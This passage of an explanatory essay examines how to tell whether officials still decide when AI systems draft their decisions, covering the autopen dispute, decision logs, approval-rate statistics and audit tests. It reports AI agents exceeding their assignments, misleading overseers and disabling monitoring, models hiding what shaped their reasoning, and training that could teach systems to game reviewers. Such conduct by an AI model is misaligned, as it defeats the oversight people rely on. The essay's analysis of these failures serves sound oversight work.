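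The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond its assignment, although agents also misbehaved when the instructions were adequate. AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

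Neither case shows an AI system ruling an institution. That would require a system to influence many decisions over a long period, in pursuit of its own goal, and to keep its influence when people tried to correct it. The agents in these cases were trying to complete tasks that people had given them. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert, though some of the activity had begun three days earlier. One agent came closest to lasting influence when it left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. But these agents were all attempting the same exercise and had no institution to control.

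The incidents do show that current AI agents sometimes mislead their overseers without being asked to. This also makes a dishonest operator harder to find. An agent secretly loyal to someone might disable its monitoring on that person's behalf, and the record of that one action could look the same as in OpenAI's cases. An investigator would need to compare many such actions to see whether they kept benefiting the same person.

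### How an institution can drift from human control

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that an institution could stop responding to people even if nobody plots it and no AI system disobeys. People influence institutions openly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A government that treats its people very badly may lose the labour and revenue it runs on.

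If AI can do the work, institutions lose some of this reason to serve people. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue from taxes on what people earn and spend, and the rest from companies. If a third of taxpayers stopped working and paying, it would lose about 27% of its revenue. If people supplied 15% of the revenue and AI companies most of the rest, the same strike would cost it only 5%. Forethought makes a similar comparison with countries rich in natural resources, whose governments often become less accountable because they depend less on taxing citizens.

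Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives the change. A company that keeps people in jobs AI can do more cheaply may lose business to a competitor that replaces them, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Those who gain economic power can also use it to influence laws and culture, which in turn affect the economy. The paper's most serious claim is that people could eventually lose so much influence that they could not get it back.

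A facade could develop gradually. In one hypothetical case, an agency that decides disability claims buys an AI system to clear its backlog. The system works well, so the agency does not replace its experienced examiners when they retire. Applicants start using AI to write longer claims, making the agency more dependent on AI to read them. The appeals office and the auditors have the same problem and buy similar systems. The law still requires an official's signature, and nobody tries to repeal that requirement because signing takes seconds and repeal would take a political fight.

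After some years, the official has no examiner who could investigate a doubtful claim, and her signature no longer affects the result. Each manager can truthfully say that he only dealt with a backlog or closed a budget gap. Nobody told the public that officials had stopped deciding, because the change was gradual. The only false statement needed to maintain the facade is the form's description of the official as the decision-maker.

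A serious reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people can keep power without being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. Norway earns a great deal from oil and still has an accountable government. If AI systems faithfully served their users, they could also read an agency's records for ordinary citizens and help them challenge its decisions.

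These examples support the reply less than they seem to, because retired voters and Norwegians live in states that still need human workers, officials and soldiers. AI might reduce all of those needs at once. Faithful AI advisers would not remove the competitive pressure either, because a company that paid for slow human checks could still lose to one that did not. Governments could require the same checks of every company, but one might hesitate for fear of falling behind a rival country. Much of the disagreement is about whether votes and legal rights would keep their force if institutions hardly needed the people who hold them, a situation no society has yet faced.

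The argument is more convincing for a single agency than for humanity as a whole. The disability agency could drift this far with AI that already exists, but a court or parliament with its own human staff could notice and force the agency to change. The loss would be much harder to reverse if the courts and parliament had drifted too.

An institution that nobody controls is also easy to capture. Forethought suggests that many people who might seize power would act only if they had an easy chance. An operator who realises that nobody examines an agency's recommendations could start choosing them himself, and the official would keep signing.

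## Signatures, medical secrecy and missing records

An official's signature shows, at most, that somebody authorised a document in her name. It doesn't show that she chose its content or even knew it. The law usually holds people to contracts they signed without reading, because the other side needs to know whom to hold responsible. A signature is therefore good evidence of who is responsible for a decision, but not of who made it.

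An American dispute about the autopen, a machine that reproduces a person's signature in ink, shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards who made a decision. Since 2025, Republicans have argued that President Joe Biden's aides used one to issue decisions he had not made. The dispute involves three questions: whether a machine signature is valid, whether Biden approved each act, and whether he was fit to be president. Answering one does not answer the others. For example, aides could act without a healthy president's knowledge, and a president in serious decline could still knowingly approve a particular pardon.

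### Whether a machine signature is valid

The US Constitution requires a president who approves a bill to "sign it". The Justice Department's 2005 legal opinion for the White House, *Whether the President May Sign a Bill*, concluded that he can direct a subordinate to put his signature on the bill, for example by autopen. This helps when he is away from Washington and a bill must take effect at once, perhaps to prevent a government shutdown. Barack Obama used an autopen in 2011 to sign an extension of surveillance powers while he was in France.

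The argument relies on old English law about agents. In 1701 Chief Justice Holt held that a man could orally tell someone else to endorse a bill of exchange in his name, with the same effect as endorsing it himself. American courts took the same view. A Kentucky court explained in 1830 that when a person's agent signs for him, "in law, the signature is his".

The Justice Department lawyers stressed that they were not suggesting a president could delegate the decision to approve a bill. On their reasoning, an autopen signature is valid if the president decided to sign and told someone to apply his name. The signature itself doesn't show whether he did. If a spoken instruction is enough, as it was in 1701, there may be no written record of the decision behind a valid signature.

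Clemency, which covers pardons and shortened sentences, requires even less paperwork. According to Racket News' *Timeline*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that clemency needs no presidential signature, as long as someone can demonstrate that the president made the decision. *Justice Department autopen investigation isn't over yet, official says*, by Rabinowitz and Reid for CNN, reports that a senior official in President Donald Trump's own Justice Department doubted that "smart people in the room" thought a president could not use an autopen for pardons. The use of an autopen is therefore a weak ground for attacking Biden's pardons.

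### Whether Biden approved each act

The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee made the most detailed case against Biden's aides. After 14 interviews and depositions, it announced in *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025) that senior staff had exercised presidential authority without Biden's direct authorisation. The committee's chairman, James Comer, declared the resulting actions "null and void".

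Much of the evidence concerns clemency near the end of Biden's term. The majority found that 32 of 51 clemency warrants carried digital copies of his signature and had no record from the time linking him to the decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden staffers exercised presidential powers without authorization, House GOP Oversight report finds*. It also described a "game of telephone" on January 19, 2025, the day before he left office, in which the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, gave an authorisation. KTLA, a Los Angeles television station, quoted the majority's finding that pardons for members of Biden's family came out of a meeting with "no contemporaneous documentation".

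These findings show that the White House kept poor records, but not that anyone other than Biden made the decisions. The committee relied on a lack of clear records showing that he made them, and it never subpoenaed him, according to CBS 58's *GOP-led Oversight Committee says Biden pardons signed by autopen are ‘void’*.

A missing record is stronger evidence that an act was unauthorised if the office usually keeps good records. Suppose that one act in 100 is unauthorised and that unauthorised acts never have a record of approval. If the office documents 95% of its genuine approvals, an act with no record has about a 17% chance of being unauthorised. If it documents only 40% of them, the chance is less than 2%. The committee treated the gaps as suspicious and also complained that record-keeping was lax, but lax record-keeping makes each gap weaker evidence. The majority had a better point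 when it wrote that lax procedure was a weakness someone "may have" exploited, because an aide could more easily slip an unauthorised pardon through such an office.

The committee's senior Democrat, Robert Garcia, called the inquiry a "sham investigation". He said that every White House official had testified that Biden fully carried out his duties, and that the testimony showed Biden had authorised every pardon and every use of the autopen. Three of the 14 witnesses invoked their constitutional right against self-incrimination, so at most 11 can have given such testimony. Those 11 also had an interest in their answer, since aides who had acted without authority would have said the same thing. The silence of the other three proves little either, because a lawyer may advise an innocent client to say nothing during a politically charged investigation.

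Biden has repeatedly said that he knew about the autopen and made every decision, according to Straight Arrow News' *Biden autopen use makes orders, pardons ‘illegitimate,’ House GOP report says*. In a July 2025 interview with the New York Times, he and his aides said that for the largest groups of commutations, he had approved the standards for deciding who qualified rather than each name, and officials then applied those standards.

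It is reasonable to call that his decision, since a president cannot study thousands of files, and governments often decide by setting rules. But it is hard to say yes or no when asked whether he approved a particular commutation. He may never have heard of the prisoner, and whoever applied the standards had to settle any doubtful cases. An official who approves the criteria for an AI system and lets it sort the applications is in much the same position, because she has real authority over the criteria but may have none over a borderline case.

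Schemmel (2026), in *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting*, later reported for Fox News on internal emails in which Justice Department officials struggled to interpret and correct clemency grants that had bypassed the pardon attorney's office. The confusion is consistent with both Biden's account and his critics', because a president can make a hasty decision without the usual vetting.

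#### The position in late 2026

Trump ordered an investigation in June 2025. That November he announced that he was terminating the actions Biden's White House had signed by autopen. Comer welcomed the termination in the House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Comer Applauds President Trump's Termination of Biden Executive Actions*. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders however they were signed, but the Constitution gives him no express power to undo a predecessor's pardons.

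In March 2026 reporters gave conflicting accounts of the criminal inquiry. A source told CBS News that prosecutors had dropped it because they never found "a legal hook" (*Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*). The senior official who spoke to Rabinowitz and Reid said it was continuing and concerned whether aides had gone beyond what Biden authorised. Biden was not under investigation.

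By July Trump was saying that he respected Biden's pardon of Anthony Fauci, a leading government scientist during the COVID-19 pandemic (Bryant, 2026, *Trump Says He 'Respects' Biden's Anthony Fauci Pardon Amid Outcry*). He still had doubts about the autopen but would not challenge the pardon, according to the conservative site Townhall (Charles, 2026, *Trump Just Said What He Will Do About Biden's Autopen Pardon*). That was a political choice, and it does not establish that Biden approved every warrant, which the public evidence leaves open.

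### Whether Biden was fit to be president

The committee's majority also claimed that Biden declined mentally and physically in office and that his staff hid it by scripting his messages, limiting access to him and avoiding unscripted events. His former aides rejected this. According to the House Oversight Committee, the aides attributed public concern about his 2024 debate against Trump to a bad cold and general worries about his age.

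A cognitive test might have narrowed the disagreement, but the majority found that Biden's doctor, Kevin O'Connor, never gave him one and that political advisers had rejected calls for one. The absence of a test does not show what its result would have been. The majority also wrote that Biden had "good days and bad days", so a test would have shown his condition only on the day he took it.

Dozens of hours of Biden's recordings may now become public. He dropped a lawsuit to block their release in July 2026, Hallas (2026) reported in *Biden drops lawsuit seeking block of memoir tapes after court loss*. He made the recordings while working on a memoir published in 2017, years before he became president, so they are weak evidence about his condition in 2024 and no evidence about who approved a pardon in 2025.

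### Senator McConnell's absence

Mitch McConnell, an 84-year-old Republican senator from Kentucky, went into hospital in June 2026 after a fall. Lee (2026), in *Mitch McConnell Returns to the Senate, Ending His Months-Long Absence*, and Roll Call's *After lengthy absence, McConnell returns to Senate* (2026) report that he came back to vote on September 14. It was his first public appearance in more than 90 days. CBS News' *Mitch McConnell returns to Capitol Hill after monthslong absence* (2026) reports that his absence had set off widespread speculation about his health.

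During McConnell's absence, his signature appeared with those of the rest of Kentucky's congressional delegation on a July 28 letter to Trump requesting a major disaster declaration for the state after severe flooding. The Daily Beast's *Missing McConnell Cornered on Using Autopen From Hospital* reported that his office would not say whether he had signed by hand or by autopen. This is a single outlet's account, and the refusal to answer does not show that he was unaware of the letter, since he could have agreed to it by telephone. Even a handwritten signature would not have shown voters how much of his office's other work he was directing.

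His votes were different, because senators must be in the chamber to vote. Nobody, including his staff, could cast McConnell's vote for him, so his absence was obvious at every roll call. The rule also left Kentucky with one vote fewer for three months. Hallas (2026), in *What legislation has Mitch McConnell's absence stalled in the Senate?*, reported in July that Republicans were worried about bills they had to pass.

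### Why medical secrecy lasts

Leaders, like other patients, have a right to medical privacy, and their doctors have a duty to protect it. No American law requires a president to publish his medical records. When the committee questioned O'Connor, his lawyers cited doctor-patient confidentiality as well as his right to silence. If doctors published every result, leaders might stop reporting symptoms or refuse tests, and the public could end up knowing less.

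The patient usually chooses the doctor. O'Connor had treated Biden since Biden was vice president, and the House Oversight Committee's majority alleged that he also had financial ties to the family. Even a doctor with no such ties has reason to keep a powerful patient's trust, and he can do so without lying by choosing which tests to run and which results to mention. A letter stating that a leader passed every test therefore gives little reassurance if the doctor left out the most relevant one.

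An ill leader's staff have their own jobs to protect, as Woodrow Wilson's household and Abdelaziz Bouteflika's circle did. The first aide to speak up will probably lose her job that day, and her colleagues will deny what she said. Each denial also makes it harder to admit the truth later, because an aide who has told reporters for a year that the leader is well cannot change her account without admitting that she misled them, even after the leader has left office.

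Some secrecy about a leader's illness comes from a sincere fear of instability. Investors may panic, a foreign enemy may see an opportunity, and, in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, supporters start to desert a leader they expect to die. Keeping the diagnosis private may do no harm if the illness lasts a week and a deputy is openly in charge. The case for secrecy is weaker when the illness lasts months, because a long silence creates rumours.

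Publishing the medical records would still not reveal who made a particular decision, because a diagnosis may show what a person was able to do but not what she did. Medical records would be even less useful for investigating an official who approves AI recommendations, since she is probably in good health. An investigator would need a record of the decision.

### A record that would show who decided

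A useful record would let an investigator reconstruct the decision from the official's side of the desk. It needs at least these entries:

| What to record | What an investigator could learn | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the official saw, in order | Whether the important facts reached her | Whether she read them |
| What the system left out, including documents it found and options it rejected | Whether another selection might have changed her mind | Documents that never entered the archive |
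| Who or what wrote the draft, with the model version and its instructions | Whose priorities shaped the draft | Preferences that training put into the model |
| Time she spent on the case | Whether she had time for a proper check | Whether she was paying attention |
| Changes between the draft and the signed version | Whether she altered the substance | Whether she agreed carefully or carelessly |
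| Her reasons, written before she saw the recommendation | Whether she had a view of her own | Help from another AI system |
| Who can alter the log | How far to trust the other entries | Shared passwords or hidden access |

Suppose an official refuses a disability claim on an AI system's advice. The signed form has her name and the date. The full record shows that the system found 40 documents and gave her a summary of six. The 34 it left out included a heart specialist's letter supporting the claim. The system had an instruction to prefer recent documents, and the letter was two years old. She signed 35 seconds after opening the file and changed nothing. An investigator could conclude that she never had a chance to weigh the letter, and could find out who wrote the instruction. Without the list of omitted documents, the same file would look like a quick but ordinary refusal.

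The timing of the official's reasons matters because people can sincerely adopt an argument and later give it as their own, as many of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment did. A sentence she writes before seeing the recommendation is better evidence of her own view. Even a short one, such as "Probably grant, but check the heart condition", would be enough to compare with what she signed.

Similar entries would have settled much of the autopen dispute. For each warrant, investigators would have needed the names or standards Biden saw, a dated note of his decision, the name of each aide who passed it on, and any later change to the list. The committee complained about the custody of his "decision binder" as well as its contents. Custody matters because a note an aide could have added later is much weaker evidence than one an archivist received the same day.

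### Why a full log can still mislead

Software can make later changes to a log easy to detect. It computes a short code, called a hash, from the text of each entry, so that changing a single letter changes the code. Each new entry includes the code of the one before, so anyone who rewrites an old entry must recompute every code after it. If an outside body, such as a court or national archive, receives the latest code every day, it can tell that the rewritten log no longer matches the codes it received.

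This method protects entries only after someone has written them, so an entry that was false from the start still has a valid code. It also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged, so an auditor needs a separate count to compare with the log. If an agency mailed 1,000 decisions to applicants and the log contains 990, ten are missing.

An operator can produce a misleading log without inventing anything, because it decides which label to record for each event. Suppose the software approves any file that an official has left untouched for 48 hours. The operator could have it record "approved by" and her name, or "approved automatically, no action by official". Both entries describe the same event, but an investigator could learn only from the second that she did nothing. "Reviewed" might likewise mean that she read the file or that it appeared on her screen.

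An AI system that writes its own log may also misdescribe its conduct, as agents did in the OpenAI and AISI incidents. Even when a system isn't deliberately hiding anything, the reasons it gives for a recommendation may not be the real ones. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When the company's model at the time used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. In the other cases, a log of that reasoning would have contained a plausible explanation that omitted what had changed the answer.

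The list of omitted documents has a similar weakness. If the system that chose the six documents also lists the other 34, any document it never found will be missing from both the summary and the list. Separate software could record what appeared on the official's screen, and an auditor could search the original archive by hand for a sample of cases. Neither the AI system nor its operator should be able to change those records.

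Even an accurate log may be too long for anyone to read. If an institution made 1,000 decisions a day, with 40 documents for each, an auditor would have 40,000 documents a day to read. She would probably ask an AI system to summarise them. If she used the system that had prepared the decisions, she would depend on its choice of what to show her, just as the official did.

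## Warning signs and how much each one proves

Investigators rarely see a complete record of how an official reached a decision, so they usually start with signs they can observe without interfering, such as how many files she signs in an hour or whose phrases appear in her written reasons. Every sign described here also has an innocent explanation, so no single sign can justify more than a closer look.

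### Signs that a condition for real authority has failed

An office-holder may have lost access to the facts if everything she hears comes through one channel. After Woodrow Wilson's stroke, his wife Edith chose which state papers he saw. In an AI-run agency, one product might sort the mail, summarise the files and draft the replies, while the official never speaks to anyone who has read a whole file. But many leaders who are fully in charge also route everything through one trusted chief of staff, because there is too much for them to read. An investigator can learn more by finding out whether anyone has recently reached the official another way, and whether doing so changed a decision.

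An official who cannot explain one of her own decisions unaided may not have understood it. This is why old friends of Algeria's President Bouteflika wanted to ask him about particular decisions. In an AI-run institution, a director might read out a polished account of a decision but be unable to answer a follow-up question. If she decides hundreds of cases a month, however, she may simply have forgotten that one.

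A confident answer from an overseer is also weak evidence that oversight is working. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the particular fault.

When an official's reasons repeat the wording of the AI system's draft, she may not have judged the case independently. A Ming emperor's order could similarly be his secretary's draft, approved in red ink. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, reports repeated warnings that review becomes "ceremonial" sign-off when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough. But officials also have good reason to copy standard legal phrases, and the official may have told the system what to write. Copied mistakes are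 stronger evidence. If the file gives an applicant's age as 45, but both the draft and the official's reasons give it as 54, she probably did not check the age against the file.

An official has no real power to refuse if none of her refusals has ever taken effect. Salazar, for example, kept giving ministers his views after the government had stopped acting on them. In an AI-run agency, a file she rejected might return under a new number, and a colleague might approve it the next day. But her refusal may still have worked, if someone corrected the fault she found before the file returned. Comparing the two versions would show whether the fault was corrected.

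### Signs from timing, volume and software updates

Odd timing can suggest that an official did not make a decision herself, as when Senator McConnell's signature appeared on a letter during his long absence from the Senate. An AI-run agency might record approvals at three in the morning, during the official's holiday, or exactly 40 seconds apart. But the timing may be innocent if software released overnight what she had decided that afternoon.

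Normal timing does not show that people are making the decisions. The security experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* doubted that timing could reliably separate AI activity from human activity, because a system can operate only during office hours. An operator could also add a random delay before each recorded approval.

The volume of approvals is stronger evidence, because it can exceed what an official has time to read. Adults typically read English at about 240 words a minute, so a 6,000-word file takes 25 minutes. An official who approves 40 such files in a day would have needed almost 17 hours to read them. She may have assistants who read the files for her, just as later Ming emperors needed secretaries to cope with the paperwork that the dynasty's founder had taken over from his chancellor. An investigator should then ask what the assistants read and how often they object.

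*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking each reviewer's approvals per hour, time per request and the age of the queue. These figures are more useful together. If the number of cases doubles while the staff and the queue stay the same size, reviewers are probably spending about half as long on each case, unless the new cases are simpler or the reviewers previously had time to spare.

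A growing number of human approvals can be a warning sign, though an agency may present it as stronger oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and in that model sending her more requests can make the whole system less safe, because she becomes more likely to approve a dangerous request buried among harmless ones. This result comes from a model, not an experiment on people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical reviewer who handles about 300 loan proposals a day, with 96 seconds for each, and treats her approvals as evidence that the oversight design has failed.

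The last sign is a change of style or policy just after a software update. Bouteflika's friends became suspicious partly because recent decisions seemed out of character. Suppose an agency's letters suddenly become warmer, and its refusals rise from 20% to 28% of claims, in the week its supplier installs a new model. The update may have changed the decisions without any official choosing the change. But agencies often introduce new rules and new software on the same day, so an investigator needs to check whether anyone approved a policy change beforehand.

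### Why a high approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve nearly all of the agent's permission requests. Approving nearly every proposal can be right if nearly every proposal is good. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 drafts, 30 of them wrong and the rest good. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the wrong drafts and rejects 1% of the good ones. Another reviewer reads nothing and rejects 3% of the drafts at random.

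For a third comparison, *EduPanel* (2026) supplies figures from real people. Experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, into which the researchers had planted errors. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct assessments. With the same rates on the 1,000 drafts, the three reviewers would compare as follows:

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts caught (of 30) | Good drafts rejected (of 970) | Approval rate | Rejections that were justified |
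|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 24 | About 10 | 96.6% | 71% |
| Rejects 3% at random | About 1 | About 29 | 97.0% | 3% |
| Performs like the EduPanel experts | About 13 | 97 | 89.0% | 12% |

The careful reviewer and the random one differ by about four approvals per 1,000 drafts. Luck alone would often move either count by five or six, so nobody could use approval rates to tell the two reviewers apart. The reviewer with the lowest approval rate looks strictest but catches only about half as many errors as the careful one.

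An auditor could distinguish the first two reviewers by re-examining the 30 or so drafts each rejected. About 24 of the careful reviewer's rejections would be justified, compared with one of the random reviewer's. This takes far less work than re-examining all 1,000 drafts, but it would not reveal any errors the reviewers approved.

An official who never refuses anything may still influence decisions before they reach her desk. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides in secret whether the government may conduct certain kinds of surveillance, was notorious for approving over 99% of applications. Its presiding judge, Walton (2013), explained to senators that this figure covered only final applications. The government first submits a proposed version, which it often changes or withdraws after the court's lawyers question it. Over three months in 2013, the court's involvement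 led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters.

Walton was defending his own court, and he conceded that deciding which changes were substantial could be a judgement call, but later figures fit his account. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports that in 2024 the court fully denied none of 352 applications, even counting as denials any that the government dropped after learning that a judge would refuse. But it modified the orders in 69 of them and denied 15 in part, about 24% in total. An official who sends an AI system's drafts back for correction could likewise have a perfect approval rate and still have a good deal of real authority.

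A record without any corrections or refusals is more suspicious. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. That is a fair conclusion when 30 drafts in 1,000 are wrong, but a weaker one when errors are rare. If the system makes one mistake in 10,000 drafts, a reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes and never rejects a good draft has about a 92% chance of approving 1,000 drafts in a row. Her record would need to be much longer before it suggested that she wasn't reviewing the drafts.

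### How to combine several weak signs

A likelihood ratio measures how much a sign should change an investigator's mind. It is the chance of seeing the sign if the official's authority is a facade, divided by the chance of seeing it if her authority is real. A sign with a ratio of 1 is equally likely in both cases, so it is worthless as evidence. The careful and random reviewers have similar approval rates, so the ratio for that sign is close to 1.

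Suppose 10 of every 100 similar offices are facades, and copied reasons appear in 60% of facades and 20% of offices with real authority. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. Among the 100 offices, 6 of the 10 facades and 18 of the other 90 would show the sign, so 6 of the 24 offices with copied reasons would be facades. The sign therefore raises the probability of a facade from 10% to 25%, which justifies an inquiry but not an accusation.

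To combine several signs, it is easier to work with odds. The starting odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9, and each independent sign multiplies them by its ratio. Three signs with a ratio of 3 give:

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/9 = 3 to 1

The probability of a facade is now 75%, although each sign alone was weak evidence. The absence of a sign is also evidence. If an office has no copied reasons, the ratio is 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 5%.

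This multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that one sign does not make another more likely, either among facades or among offices with real authority. Suppose a backlog makes an official approve files quickly, copy the draft's reasons and stop sending files back. If backlogs occur in 60% of facades and 20% of other offices, and always produce all three signs, then an investigator who sees all three learns only that there is a backlog. The combined ratio is 3, not 27, and the probability of a facade is still 25%, not the 75% that multiplying would give.

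In practice, most warning signs overlap only partly. One way to judge the overlap is to ask whether the second sign would still be surprising given the first. If an official has 30 seconds for each file, copied wording is unsurprising, but it would still be surprising if the software later reversed the official's refusal, because haste does not explain that.

Reassuring evidence can overlap as well. If two reviewers each independently miss 20% of errors, both will miss only 4%. If they rely on the same AI summary, they might miss the same 20%. Ghanem makes this point about software checks, where two organisations with separate management and finances may share blind spots because they license the same model.

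The percentages in these examples are invented. So few facades are known that investigators would have to estimate the ratios from experience. They should then check whether their conclusion still holds with a less favourable estimate.

### What happens when people are judged by a sign

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalized this into the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026).

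An agency worried about rubber-stamping might require its officials to override 3% of the AI system's drafts. A reviewer who rejects 3% of drafts at random would meet that quota, but in every 1,000 drafts she would catch about one error and wrongly reject 29 good ones. If the drafts are benefit decisions, some of those rejections will delay payments to people entitled to them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

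Some targets meant to ensure human review are easy to meet without reviewing anything. An official who must spend at least five minutes on each file can leave it open while she answers email, and one who must give reasons in her own words can have another AI system rephrase the draft. After Woodrow Wilson's stroke, his staff similarly put the Senate's report within reach of his good hand because they expected the senators to look for signs that he was working.

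The AI system can also adapt to the measure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that where AI agents' abilities grow faster than human oversight, an agent can raise the measured result while what it is meant to measure gets worse. If a developer rewards a system for low override rates, for example, training may favour drafts that reviewers find hard to fault, whether or not the drafts are right.

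Keeping measures of human review secret would make them harder to game, but *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot properly analyse a system without knowing what it is optimised for. An agency could reduce this conflict by publishing what its auditors measure while keeping secret which closed cases they will re-examine. It also helps to choose measures that are hard to meet without reviewing the drafts. For example, to get a high share of justified rejections, a reviewer has to find drafts that are wrong. But she could do this by rejecting only the most obvious errors, so auditors also need to check some of her approvals.

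### What outsiders can see

Outsiders have long tried to judge a leader's condition from scraps of evidence. An article from the Hoover Institution describes a blog that tracked Venezuelan President Hugo Chávez's cancer through his statements, his doctors' movements, changes to his schedule and campaign photographs. Chávez claimed to have recovered, but he died in March 2013. The same article describes a false alarm in Zimbabwe, where rumours spread in 2012 that President Robert Mugabe was dead, although he lived until 2019.

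*Signals in the Noise* draws on interviews with 14 experts to examine how far similar methods could detect a loss of control over AI. In one of its scenarios, an institution properly authorises an AI system, which then gradually exceeds its role. Outsiders might notice contract changes that keep widening the system's scope, purchases shifting towards fewer suppliers, or budgets that no longer match the stated strategy. They might also see job advertisements for safety staff disappear, or public statements change from "AI-assisted" to "AI-driven".

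According to the paper, procurement, budget and regulatory records are easy to obtain but of only medium value, and outsiders are unlikely to catch the problem directly. A contract may show that an agency has given its AI system more work, but not whether an official still examines the results. The paper's methods are also untested, because it found no confirmed case of the kind they are meant to detect.

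Another source of evidence is the transcripts of conversations with AI systems that users post online. *Signals in the Noise* describes how the Loss of Control Observatory searched more than 183,000 of these transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. It identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals while avoiding oversight. The transcripts show how systems treat their users, so they provide little evidence of how an official works through a private queue. But people who receive an agency's decisions could share their letters, and a journalist with a few hundred of them could look for the same mistake copied from one letter to another.

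The paper notes that a fault in a supplier's AI agent can spread to hundreds of client organisations, none of which can see what is happening at the others. An outsider, such as a journalist, could collect published figures from many agencies and check whether refusals rose in the same week at every agency using one supplier but stayed level elsewhere. Because a change in the law would probably have affected both groups, that pattern would be good evidence that the software had changed the decisions, though officials might still have noticed the change and accepted it.

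Auditors with access to internal records can go further by comparing rejected drafts, reading times and update dates. Legislators can often demand those records and question the official in public. Neither should give much weight to an institution's assurance that a person reviews every decision. *Signals in the Noise* advises treating AI companies' safety disclosures as statements by an interested party, even when accurate, and an agency defending its procedures has the same kind of interest.

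## Tests that show whose choice decides the outcome

Reading times and approval rates come from watching an official at work. An auditor can learn more from experiments, because real authority is a matter of cause and effect. Experiments can test whether the institution would produce a different outcome if the official wanted one, and whether the official's decision would change if the AI system favoured a different outcome.

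### Two measures of influence

Suppose each case can end in one of two ways, A or B. The adviser's flip rate measures how much the AI system's preference matters:

Flip rate = P(A | adviser favours A) − P(A | adviser favours B)

Here P(A | adviser favours A) is the share of cases that end in A when the AI recommends A. The human's influence is the same difference, with the choice she made before seeing any advice in place of the AI's preference:

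Human influence = P(A | human first chose A) − P(A | human first chose B)

The flip rate has a simple link to how often people follow the adviser. If a coin makes the AI favour A in half the cases and B in the other half, then:

Share following the adviser = ½ × P(A | adviser favours A) + ½ × P(B | adviser favours B)

Every case ends in A or B, so P(B | adviser favours B) equals 1 − P(A | adviser favours B). Substituting this gives:

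Share following the adviser = (1 + flip rate) / 2

A flip rate of 0.72 therefore means that people followed the adviser 86% of the time, as the analysts in Anthropic's experiment did. Even if the adviser had no influence, their decisions would still match its advice in half the cases.

The two measures are most useful together. In this invented example, the official first chose A in half the cases, and the coin was independent of her choice. The table gives the share of cases that ended in A:

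| | AI favours A | AI favours B |
|---|---|---|
| Official first chose A | 100% | 30% |
| Official first chose B | 70% | 0% |

Averaging down the columns gives a flip rate of 85 − 15 = 70 points, and averaging across the rows gives a human influence of 65 − 35 = 30 points. They add up to 100 because the outcome always matched the choice of the official and the AI when they agreed, so only their disagreements could go either way. If both measures were close to zero, someone or something else would be deciding the cases, perhaps a colleague who handles the files after the official signs them.

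A match between the outcome and the official's first choice can mislead if the AI's preference isn't assigned at random. In a clear-cut case, the facts lead the official and the AI to the same answer, so the outcome would match her choice even if nobody had read it. Assigning the AI's preference by coin flip removes this correlation. Varying what the official asks for would be a more direct test. If she is content with either of two lawful priorities, she could flip a coin to decide which one to announce, and an auditor could check whether the decisions change.

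#### Why both options must be defensible

If A is plainly better than B, an official who follows the AI towards A may have recognised the better option herself. The flip rate would then reflect both her own judgement and her deference to the AI. The experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, gave people one best option and three worse ones, so it tested whether advisers could mislead them. An agency could not ethically run the same test on real applicants.

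Even with two good options, a high flip rate does not show that the official was careless, because the test cannot distinguish justified persuasion from going along with the AI. Herdagdelen and colleagues looked for one sign of the difference by checking whether the agent's preference led analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The effect was 23 percentage points but too imprecise to settle the question (p = 0.110). An auditor could also vary the quality of the AI's arguments to see whether the official accepts good ones and rejects poor ones, which would show that the official is at least judging them.

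### Five tests

#### Seeded errors

Airports have long tested their security staff with false threats. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of the X-ray images of passengers' bags that a screener examines. If she presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows her whether it was false. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added picture, in case it contains a real weapon.

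In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted how well they caught people the airport sent through with real prohibited items.

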